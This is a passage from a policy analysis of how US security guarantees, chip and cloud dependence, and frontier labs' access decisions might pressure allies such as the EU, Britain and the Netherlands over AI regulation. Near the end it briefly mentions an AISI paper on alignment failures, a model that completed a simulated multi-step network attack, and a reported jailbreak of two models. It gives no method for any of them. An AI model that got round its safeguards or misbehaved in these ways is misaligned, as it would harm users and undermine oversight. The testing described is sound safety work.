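(*p_r* − *p_c*) × *L* + (*q_r* − *q_c*) × *S* > *C* + *F*.

In a hypothetical example, losing American help would cost an ally €1 trillion, and refusing to repeal a law raises the chance of losing it by half a percentage point. Avoiding that added risk is worth €5 billion, so a government could reasonably give up a valuable law even if it considers the loss of American help very unlikely. But nobody can measure a change of half a percentage point in the chance that an alliance fails, so a minister can justify either conceding or refusing by choosing a suitable estimate.

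### Open threats

American politicians can explicitly tie military help to an ally's regulation, as JD Vance did in September 2024, when he was Trump's running mate. He suggested in an interview that American support for NATO should depend on Europe's respect for free speech, according to Business Insider's *JD Vance suggested the US's support for NATO could be pulled* (2024). Vance claimed that an EU official had threatened to arrest Elon Musk, the owner of X, for giving Trump a platform. He seemed to mean a letter in which Thierry Breton, then an EU commissioner, had reminded Musk of X's legal duty to limit harmful content.

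Vance was still a candidate for vice president, and five weeks later he said that Trump would keep the country in NATO (Czuczka, 2024, *Vance says Trump would keep US in NATO*). But he returned to the theme as vice president in February 2025, when he asked whether American taxpayers would keep paying for troops in Germany if Germans could go to jail for "posting a mean tweet" (Martin, 2025, *Vance criticizes Germany's free speech laws at CPAC summit*). The German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, replied that Europe would stick to its rules.

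Neither remark produced a visible concession. The Commission issued preliminary findings against X in July 2024, over its paid blue check marks and advertising records, and fined the company in December 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether the 17-month gap was ordinary procedure or included some hesitation about Washington. In any case, Vance was complaining about speech on platforms, not AI safety.

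The administration has shown once that it will withhold military help to get what it wants. In early March 2025, after a public row between Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, it suspended arms deliveries to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence. It restored both on March 11, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Ukraine has no American defence commitment, and the demand had nothing to do with regulation. But other European governments saw how quickly the US could cut off intelligence and equipment, much of which they also rely on.

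Proving explicit linkage requires a record of an American official attaching the condition. Evidence that an ally anticipated retaliation is more likely to come from the ally, such as advice to ministers that lists American retaliation among the risks. If fear for their defence drives concessions, governments that feel threatened by Russia should also concede more readily than governments that trade as much with the United States but feel safer.

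### The security case for the 2025 trade deal

European officials were unusually open about this fear when they defended the July 2025 trade deal, in which the EU accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its goods. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said the day after the deal that it was about security and Ukraine as well as trade. In late August, Sabine Weyand, the Commission's most senior trade civil servant, said more bluntly that there was a land war in Europe, that Europe depended completely on the United States, and that member states had not been prepared to risk further escalation.

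The timing of the deal supports this argument. Two weeks before it, Trump agreed to sell NATO members weapons for Ukraine. On August 18, European leaders, including the Commission's president, were at the White House asking for American security guarantees for Ukraine. Three days later, the EU and the US published their joint statement, which included an EU plan to buy more American arms.

But Šefčovič and Weyand were defending an unpopular deal, and Ukraine was a more dignified reason to give for accepting it than German car exports. Comparing member states doesn't settle the matter either. France has its own nuclear weapons, and its prime minister, François Bayrou, described the deal as submission, which fits the security explanation. Ireland fits it less well. It has no American defence commitment, but its government was among the keenest to avoid a trade war because Ireland sells the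 United States a lot of medicine. Germany had both security and trade reasons to accept the deal.

Security fears may explain much of the deal, but the EU's concession was on tariffs. EU officials said they felt too dependent on American protection to risk escalation, yet they signed nothing that would change the AI Act. This is fairly strong evidence that Europe did not have to give up AI safety rules in exchange for protection in 2025, although fear could still affect how firmly the Commission enforces those rules.

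### Britain's reversal on Huawei

Two earlier technology disputes left a much fuller record. In both, Washington wanted an ally to restrict its business with China.

The first concerned Huawei, a Chinese maker of mobile network equipment, which the United States wanted Britain to exclude from its 5G networks. On January 28, 2020, after a review of more than a year, the British government compromised by barring Huawei from the sensitive "core" of the networks and limiting it to 35% of the rest. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical adviser, believed it could manage the remaining risk.

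Britain shares intelligence with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes arrangement. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020) reports that Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, urged Britain to "relook" at the decision, and that one of his officials warned in February that the decision would threaten intelligence sharing.

On June 2 Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, told British MPs that Huawei could affect where the United States stationed its aircraft. He was speaking for himself, but he advised them not to treat this as a bluff. When Kevan Jones, a Labour MP, asked whether such statements were just threats meant to change British policy, Cotton said no, according to the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). He pointed out that his bill to keep F-35 fighters out of countries with Huawei 5G networks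 applied to every such country.

Jones and Cotton were arguing about the difference between a threat and a warning. Someone who makes a threat can choose not to carry it out, while a warning describes a consequence that would follow anyway. Cotton's version was a warning that if Chinese hackers could get into the commercial networks that carried shipping orders for an air base, they might delay parts for its fighters, which would give the Pentagon a reason to put the fighters somewhere else. British officials rejected a similar argument about intelligence because classified material did not travel over public 5G networks. But Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2021) had already observed, in a statement from July 2019, that the real issue was whether Britain's partners could trust it, rather than whether the channels were safe.

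The American warnings of January and February had not changed British policy. On May 15, more than two weeks before Cotton spoke to MPs, the US Commerce Department tightened its sanctions on Huawei. Companies anywhere now needed an American licence to use controlled American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. Since nearly all advanced chipmaking relied on such technology, Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips or find a way to make its own without American tools. The NCSC doubted that it could vouch for the resulting products in either case. The sanctions also affected the British inspectors who examined Huawei's equipment at a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The centre legally belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, so the company could no longer send the affected products and designs there.

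On July 14, sixty days after the sanctions, Britain banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered the removal of existing equipment by 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* attributes the decision to the sanctions. Ministers expected the decision to cost up to £2 billion and to delay 5G by two or three years in total.

The Defence Committee also concluded that the government banned Huawei because of the technical effects of the sanctions. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gave the same explanation on the day of the ban. The committee thought the government should have acted earlier to protect its alliances, which implies that the government had not. Ministers told the committee that intelligence sharing had not changed during the dispute, though they would have been reluctant to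 admit a change.

The NCSC's written analysis shows that Britain was responding partly to measures the United States had not yet taken. NCSC experts thought that if Huawei found a way around the sanctions, Washington would very probably keep changing them until they worked. But they expected more sanctions, not the loss of intelligence.

British politics was also turning against Huawei. Almost 40 Conservative MPs had rebelled over the company in March, according to Business Insider's *The UK says it will remove Huawei from its 5G network*, and opposition grew after the pandemic and China's crackdown in Hong Kong. Segal's *The United Kingdom Bans Huawei From 5G Networks* treats worsening relations with China as a second cause of the ban and cites a poll in which 83% of respondents distrusted China. The US sanctions gave Boris Johnson's government a technical reason for a change that many of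 its own MPs wanted.

### Dutch limits on chipmaking machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the sale of a $150 million machine to a Chinese customer. American officials wanted to stop the sale but had no direct legal way to do so. They could require a licence if American parts made up more than 25% of a foreign product's value, but an audit found that ASML's machine was below that threshold, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*.

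So US officials relied on persuasion, holding at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch. Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block the sale. On July 18, 2019, the White House gave Rutte an intelligence report on what might follow if China got the technology. The export licence had expired on June 30, and the Dutch did not renew it. Reuters' sources did not describe any US threat involving Dutch defence.

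The 2023 export limits covered older machines and took longer to agree. On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted its own exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Dutch and Japanese companies could have undone these controls by developing substitutes. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, American officials therefore wanted both countries to ban sales of such substitutes to China and to stop exporting advanced lithography machines there. In November, according to the Dutch think tank HCSS, Dutch trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher insisted that the Netherlands would limit ASML's exports on its own terms.

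The three governments reached an understanding in late January 2023, soon after Rutte visited President Biden. Schreinemacher told parliament about the new controls on March 8, and they took effect on September 1, nearly eleven months after the American rules. The Dutch controls covered three of ASML's four deep ultraviolet systems, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. Chinese customers used the delay to buy more Dutch chipmaking equipment, and their imports of it rose by 65% in the first seven months of 2023, according to *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023), from the Polish research institute OSW.

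It is less clear how the United States applied pressure this time. Van der Lugt (2024), in *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, writes that American negotiators brought US support for Ukraine into the negotiations. If true, this would be the clearest known link between defence and an ally's technology policy, but van der Lugt gives no source.

American jurisdiction over ASML's products is a better documented source of pressure. In October 2023, weeks after the Dutch controls took effect, Washington extended its own rules to some older ASML machines by cutting the 25% threshold to zero. American officials had been considering a lower threshold since 2019, so the Dutch government must have known this was possible. That gave it a reason to accept controls it could help write.

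The Dutch government had security reasons too. *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) cites the military uses of advanced chips and describes the order as neutral between countries. ASML, the country's largest technology company, had reported several data thefts since 2015, and the Dutch intelligence services considered China the biggest threat to the country's technological position. ASML's revenue weighed against the order, as did a good deal of resentment at what the Dutch saw as American bullying, according to the think tank CEPA.

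By April 2024 the Biden administration was also asking the Dutch to stop companies from servicing machines they had already sold to China (Fortune, 2024). Two years later John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China Committee, urged the administration to curb ASML's sales because the company planned to ship more deep ultraviolet machines to China that autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). The model represents these demands as *F*, the cost of inviting further requests. The Dutch experience suggests that this cost can be substantial even for a close ally.

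### Whether the cases carry over to AI safety rules

In both cases Washington wanted an ally to add a restriction, for a security reason that the ally's own intelligence services partly shared. A demand to weaken an AI safety rule would require the ally to loosen a restriction instead. An American official can say with some plausibility that Chinese equipment near an air base endangers pilots, but it is much harder to argue that sharing intelligence with France becomes unsafe because a company has to test a model for dangerous abilities. The EU's AI Act also does not stop allied armies from using the AI they want, because it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

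Dutch and British ministers could tell voters that they were protecting the country from Chinese spying, but a minister who dropped a testing requirement at American request would have no such explanation. The country's own security agencies might also object, since they too worry about AI systems that can break into computer networks.

The US government could still make a security argument against part of the AI Act. American officials increasingly treat the most capable models as a matter of national security, so they could argue that technical documents given to the EU's AI Office might leak to China. This is speculation, but the argument would resemble the American one against Huawei, and allied intelligence services might take it seriously. The EU's obvious response, short of repeal, would be to handle the documents more securely.

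The Huawei case also casts doubt on whether intelligence sharing is Washington's strongest source of leverage. Months of US warnings about the Five Eyes did not change British policy, but a US restriction on chips changed it within sixty days.

### Distrust of American protection

A government that concedes for the sake of its defence must believe that conceding makes American protection more reliable. Since 2025 that has become harder to believe. Denmark's military intelligence service wrote in December 2025 that the United States was using the threat of high tariffs to impose its will and no longer ruled out military force, even against allies. The following month Trump made his tariff threat over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a founding member of NATO. If an ally can be threatened over its own territory, dropping a digital law is unlikely to make it much safer. In the model, *q_c*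 rises toward *q_r*, so the security term shrinks however large *S* is.

European governments have also begun to reduce *S* itself. In May 2025 the EU created a €150 billion fund to lend its members money for weapons, most of whose value must come from Europe and a few partner countries. A month later NATO members agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. European countries will lose less if American forces leave once they can do more without them. But building that capacity will take many years, and some of the new money will buy American aircraft and missiles that depend on American software and spare parts.

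Distrust may make allies more cautious about opposing the United States. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1984 that a state that fears abandonment has a reason to support its ally more closely, to give the ally a reason to stay. A Polish or Estonian government that thinks American troops might leave could reasonably oppose a fine on Google for that reason, even while it builds up its own army.

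The events of 2026 fit both views. Security worries helped keep the EU from retaliating during the Greenland dispute, but they did not stop the Commission from fining Google in July. Reports of the American demand in October over the Digital Markets Act mention steel tariffs but not troops or intelligence. Tariffs are probably the more credible threat. American forces use their bases in Germany for operations in the Middle East and Africa, so a president who closed them over a European regulation would give up something the United States needs.

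## Chips and cloud services

American sanctions changed British policy on Huawei because almost every advanced chipmaker relied on American technology. Allied countries also depend on the United States for the chips that train and run AI models, and for the cloud services through which many companies and ministries rent computing power. These supplies are chokepoints, meaning that one country controls them and can withhold them from others. A US president who wanted to punish a country for its AI rules could therefore try to cut off the computing power its AI runs on.

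### How a chokepoint gives a government power

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is the standard account of how governments gain power from global economic networks. It argues that these networks tend to form around a few hubs. A bank joins the payment system that other banks already use, and a company picks the cloud service its programmers know, so the largest services keep growing. A government with legal authority over a hub can then use it against people abroad who have no alternative. Many scholars had expected the networks to spread power among countries, because each country would need the others.

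A government with power over a network's hub can cut off access to it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, has been used in both ways. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after the United States pressed for it and the EU required it. Secret monitoring can go on for years because it doesn't drive customers away, as a cutoff can by warning them that they could be next.

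A government with the hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's owners obey. In 2019, Farrell and Newman thought the United States was well placed to watch internet traffic but less ready to cut people off from the internet.

### What allies buy from American companies

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* tracks five major AI chip designers, four of them American (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) and one Chinese (Huawei). TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the American designers' chips, with memory from South Korean companies and chipmaking machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Allies could therefore restrict the supply of AI chips themselves, though American law also applies to most of these suppliers.

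Europe's cloud market was worth €61 billion in 2024, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70% of it, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European companies' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. The largest of them, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2% each. Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of the country's cloud spending. The Japanese government used only American suppliers for its shared cloud until 2023, when it conditionally admitted a local one, Sakura Internet.

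Ownership of AI computing power is similarly concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies owned 71% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Chips and cloud services give the US government different kinds of leverage. Chips keep working after delivery, so an export ban would leave a country's existing data centers running and hurt it gradually, as its machines aged and its rivals bought better ones. A ban on cloud services would act faster, because a provider can close an account the day the ban takes effect.

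### American laws that apply abroad

The Commerce Department's export rules cover goods that leave the United States and also many foreign goods made with American technology. The sanctions on Huawei relied on this control over foreign goods, and a similar provision covers advanced AI chips. When the department rewrote its chip rules in November 2026, it kept that provision's worldwide scope, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out. If a French company designed a powerful AI chip and had it made in Taiwan, American rules would probably still apply to the chip. Most allies can currently receive such chips without a licence, but Washington could change that by adding a country to a list.

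Since the Supreme Court ended the emergency tariffs, chip controls have been one of the faster ways for a president to penalize another country. The November rule took effect the day it was published, and the public has 60 days afterwards to comment. A Section 301 tariff, by contrast, requires an investigation and a hearing before it can take effect.

The main law on access to data is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. The US can also use sanctions to cut individuals off from American services. Sanctions rest on the same emergency powers act that Trump had used for tariffs, and the Supreme Court's decision on tariffs did not remove the power to impose sanctions.

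### Chip limits for allies

The Biden administration came close to using chip exports as a general tool of foreign policy. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 15, 2025, would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes three tiers. The top tier had 19 low-risk destinations with generally unrestricted access, and the bottom tier had 25 embargoed ones, including China. Every other country was in the middle tier and could buy chips up to a limit.

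The rule put ten EU members, including France, Germany and Ireland, in the top tier and the other 17, including Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states, in the middle tier. The standard limit for a middle-tier country was roughly 50,000 of the leading chips of the time through 2027. A government could double this limit by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States.

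The stated criterion for grouping countries was the risk that chips would end up in China or in the wrong hands. The AI Act can't explain why France and Poland were in different groups, because it applies equally in both. Military alliance can't explain the grouping either, since Ireland is outside NATO but was in a more favorable group than Poland, one of NATO's most committed members. Still, the rule showed that Washington could make access to computing power conditional on a friendly government's laws, and a later administration could choose different conditions.

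Trump's officials withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. They said it burdened American business and hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule, so the allies' objections seem to have helped change American policy.

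The formal repeal came only with the November 2026 rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. The list includes Thailand, which has a defence treaty with the United States, but not Japan, South Korea, Australia or any European country. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Companies with American headquarters can still receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the sales, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

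The rule also requires data centers anywhere to get a licence before using new American chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China. The threshold Morrison Foerster reports equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model that analysts use as a standard unit. To comply, a data center in Frankfurt or Osaka has to find out who ultimately owns its larger customers. This resembles the panopticon effect, because American officials can ask to see the records that American rules create about foreign customers.

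Countries that tolerate evasion of the rule may face import restrictions or a lower status under the export rules. These penalties are for helping China, so an ally could avoid them and still keep every requirement in its AI laws.

### The threat of August 2025

In a post on his social media site on August 25, 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and "export restrictions on our highly protected technology and chips" over foreign digital taxes, "Digital Services Legislation" and "Digital Markets Regulations" (Butler, 2025, *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*). The last two terms match the names of the EU's platform and competition laws, although Trump named no country. He did not mention AI laws.

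The European Commission replied that regulating economic activity on its own territory was its "sovereign right", according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025). It also said it had told American negotiators that the two laws were not open to negotiation. Less than two weeks later, it fined Google in the antitrust case.

The US does not seem to have imposed the chip limits that Trump threatened in 2025 over digital taxes. When he returned to the subject in June 2026, he threatened a 100% tariff, as PBS News' *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports* (2026) reported. The new chip rule that November did not target France, Italy, Spain or Britain, although all four had digital taxes when he made the 2025 threat.

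### What Washington asks of chip buyers

A month before that threat, on July 23, 2025, Trump issued an order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, that set up a program to sell more American AI abroad. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and the government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The aim is to get foreign customers to build on American technology before China can offer an equivalent.

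The order does not require buyers to repeal or avoid any AI regulation. Companies' proposals must name the countries they want to sell to and comply with American export controls. But the order directs a group of officials, led by the secretary of state, to help partner countries create "pro-innovation" regulatory conditions and to study foreign rules that put American products at a disadvantage. A testing requirement for models could easily come up in talks with those countries. If a diplomat raised it while offering a subsidized data center, that would link the offer to regulation less explicitly than a formal condition would, and any effect would be hard to document.

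The EU's August 2025 trade deal with the United States makes US help with chip exports conditional on the EU's technology security rules. The EU plans to buy $40 billion of chips and to "adopt and maintain technology security requirements in line with those of the United States", so that technology does not leak to "destinations of concern", according to the Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union Framework on an Agreement*. The United States will "endeavor to facilitate" the exports once those requirements are in place. An EU official called this a key term of the deal, according to Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025).

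With this condition, Washington is asking the EU to add safeguards against China, much as it asked the Dutch to restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Some AI safety researchers might welcome this because they want data centers to be better protected against the theft of powerful models. The condition gives the EU no reason to drop risk assessments or incident reports.

Neither side of the US-EU chip deal has made a firm commitment. CEPA's *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means* notes that the text doesn't specify who will buy the chips or by when. CEPA counts about $26 billion in planned European spending on public AI computing, much of it for buildings and operations. The United States does not guarantee supply. CEPA expects that American officials might approve sites individually and require inspections and reporting, which could bring back something like the Biden tiers.

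### The prosecutor's email account

The best-known cutoff in an allied country affected Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. On February 6, 2025, Trump ordered sanctions against him over the court's actions toward the United States and Israel. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

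Microsoft disputes part of this. Its president, Brad Smith, said in June that it had not stopped serving the court, according to JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. But a Microsoft spokesperson had also said that the company was in touch with the court throughout "the process that led to excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services", according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Smith was talking about the court, while the Associated Press was reporting on Khan alone, so both accounts could be true. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court shut off Khan's access. Microsoft declined to explain what it meant by "disconnection", and the court declined to comment, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*.

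There is no public evidence that an American official told Microsoft to close the account, and the sanctions made such an order unnecessary. Americans who provide services to a sanctioned person risk up to 20 years in prison, so a cautious company may stop service before anyone asks, and may go further than the law requires. The Dutch government, as the court's host, has been talking to its suppliers to prevent such a cutoff.

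Microsoft has since tried to reduce the risk. Its lawyers concluded that the company only provides a technical platform and that customers decide which employees may use it, according to a German report cited by Techzine. Microsoft also promised European governments a contract clause that would let it challenge an order to suspend their services in court. Washington had sanctioned eleven people at the International Criminal Court by December 2025, and Microsoft was still supplying the court. The court was moving to OpenDesk, an office suite from a German state-owned company, but its evidence systems also relied on American suppliers.

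European sanctions can also lead a US provider to suspend its services. In July 2025, after the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft suspended its services to the company and restored them days later. Lawfare observed that the EU had just used a power it had vocally opposed.

The Khan case matters for AI rules because sanctions could also cut off a regulator's email account. Tech Policy Press' *Washington Could Activate a Kill Switch to Terminate European Access* describes reports that the Trump administration was considering sanctions on the officials who carry out the Digital Services Act. An official under financial sanctions for enforcing the AI Act could lose access to American software and payment cards, and colleagues could worry that they would be next. Closing a few accounts would also cost American companies almost nothing, so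 this threat is more believable than a threat to end services to a whole country.

### What a cutoff would cost the United States

A general cloud cutoff would be very expensive for the companies that carried it out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in about €43 billion from European cloud customers in 2024, according to Synergy. American manufacturers and banks would suffer too, because their European offices and suppliers run on the same services. In the model of tariff threats, *L* would be very large, but *p_r* would be very small.

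Even a threat can reduce sales. CSIS's *Why Greenland Could Spur Europe's Digital Awakening* argues that American pressure over Greenland could significantly reduce American companies' long-term share of the European market. The cloud companies have therefore offered assurances. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* reports that, by some accounts, services would continue for at least six months after a cutoff order. If so, customers would have time to move their most important data, and governments would have time to negotiate.

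Withholding chips would cost American companies less. The EU hopes to build up to five AI "gigafactories", very large data centers with about 100,000 chips each. At $40,000 a chip, roughly the price of a current Nvidia model, the half a million chips for all five would cost $20 billion. But they are only about 8% of the 5.9 million chips Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026, and while chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell them to other buyers. The US government could also easily present licensing delays as routine security checks.

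The main obstacle to a chip ban is probably the administration's own export policy. Trump's officials want other countries to depend on American AI, and in 2025 they criticized Biden for treating friendly countries as second-class customers. If the US banned chip exports to a country over a digital tax, every potential buyer would see that relying on American AI carries a political risk. In *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, Chavez (2026) argues that Washington can't promise allies it will never cut them off, but that it could set clear rules for when it would.

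### Chinese and European alternatives

These threats would carry little weight if allies could easily buy computing elsewhere, but China offers less of an alternative than its industry's size suggests. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output will be equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power. Huawei's entire output would fill only a little over two of the five planned European gigafactories, if each has the computing power of 100,000 of Nvidia's current chips.

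A shortage of fast memory is the main limit on Huawei's AI chip production, and much of the memory it has used came from foreign stockpiles and smuggling. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese customers also want Huawei's chips, so Europe would get few of them.

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that certain Huawei chips had probably been made in violation of American export rules. According to Steptoe, companies anywhere in the world could therefore face penalties for using them. American law thus helps protect US control over the supply of advanced chips by making the main Chinese alternative legally risky, apart from European governments' own distrust of Huawei.

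Europe's computing projects mostly reduce its dependence on American cloud companies but leave it dependent on American chips. JUPITER, the supercomputer that Germany inaugurated in September 2025, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia processors, and the gigafactories are likely to need American chips too. The projects still have some value to a government that fears a sudden cutoff, because a European operator that already has its chips can keep using them for years.

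The "sovereign" clouds that American companies now sell in Europe offer less protection, because their parent companies remain subject to American law. FOTI, a think tank, warned in a study reported by Dawn that such services could still fall under the CLOUD Act and that Washington could force their suppliers to stop maintenance. It rated 16 of 28 European countries, including Germany, Poland and Britain, as highly exposed to an American cutoff.

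In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a technology sovereignty package covering chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said one aim was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The package would sort cloud services into tiers of sovereignty, making it hard for American companies to handle the most sensitive government work, according to Heiber (2026), who represents the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and opposes the plan.

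### Whether the dependence has changed any AI safety rule

There is no documented case of an ally weakening an AI safety rule to keep its access to American chips or cloud services. The US has explicitly threatened to restrict access to chips over regulation only once, and that threat concerned taxes, platforms and competition. The European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act less than three months later, but the US had not demanded a delay when it made the threat, and the Commission had publicly refused the demands the US did make.

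South Korea provides a stronger test, because it relies on Nvidia and still kept its AI Basic Act. On October 31, 2025, less than three months before the act took effect, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the Korean government and Korean companies. If American officials had wanted to trade chips for regulation, that was a good moment to do it. (Korea had some leverage of its own, since Nvidia's chips need Korean memory.)

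Private hints would leave less evidence than public threats. A ministry that hopes for a large American data center might leave a testing duty out of a draft bill, and nobody outside would know. But the public response to the threats has mostly gone against Washington's wishes. European governments have responded by planning to buy less from American cloud companies, and the sovereignty tiers have become another European rule that American businesses object to.

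## Access to American AI models and the labs' own lobbying

An ally with plenty of chips would still depend on American companies for most of the best AI models. These companies, often called frontier labs, have interests in foreign regulation that don't always match the US government's. A lab can withhold a product from a country whose rules it dislikes, refuse to let that country's officials test a model, or lobby against a draft law. A change in US policy can make the labs more willing to do these things, or leave them little choice.

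### Delayed and withheld products

In June 2024 Apple announced that it would not bring Apple Intelligence, its new set of AI features, to European iPhones that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which could require it to make such features work with rivals' products, and said this might endanger users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the announcement as an admission that the features would disadvantage competitors. European iPhone users got the features at the end of March 2025, five months after Americans. The EU had not softened the law in the meantime, and the Commission had just specified in more detail what Apple had to open up.

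In June 2024 Meta postponed the European launch of its chatbot because the Irish data protection regulator had asked it to delay training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. In July it said it would not release its next image-reading models in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Both disputes were mainly about privacy law. The chatbot reached Europe in March 2025 with fewer features, but when Meta released its Llama 4 models the next month, the licence still barred companies based in the EU from building on them.

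Neither company blamed the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. These cases show that American companies will hold back AI products over European law, but not that AI safety rules are the reason.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece on the website UnHerd, cites broader figures from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, relative to the United States. Smith argues that regulatory friction is already reducing Britain's access. But Britain has no general AI law, so its 7% must have other causes, such as privacy rules that it largely inherited from the EU. If the EU's figure would also have been 7% without its additional laws, those laws explain about four of its 11 percentage points, or a little over a third. Those laws include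 the Digital Markets Act, so the AI Act's share would be smaller still.

A threat to leave the EU altogether would be much stronger, but it is hard to believe. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to do so. The largest fine for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A large company that earns more than 3% of its revenue in the EU would therefore lose more revenue by leaving for a year than it would pay in the largest fine. Meta took in nearly a quarter of its 2024 revenue in Europe, including countries outside the EU. Revenue is not profit, and a company might expect more than one fine, but the gap is wide. Delaying one product for a few months would cost a company far less, so governments can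 more easily believe that threat, though they also have less reason to fear it.

### Britain's access by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Its October 2026 paper *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for example, concerns a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. But the institute cannot make a company hand over a model and relies on the labs' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government in 2025, but neither is legally binding.

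This arrangement helped Britain in April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company offered it only to selected partners. The British institute was able to test the model, which was the first to complete its simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Germany's cybersecurity agency learned about the model in talks with Anthropic but could not test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* reports that the institute was the only body outside the United States with access at the time, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to give access to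 about 70 more organizations.

Britain lost access to two American models in June, despite its privileged position. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Trump's order of June 2 had asked labs for an early look at their most capable models, ahead of any other trusted partner. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos 5 and its more widely available relative, Fable 5, citing a reported "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

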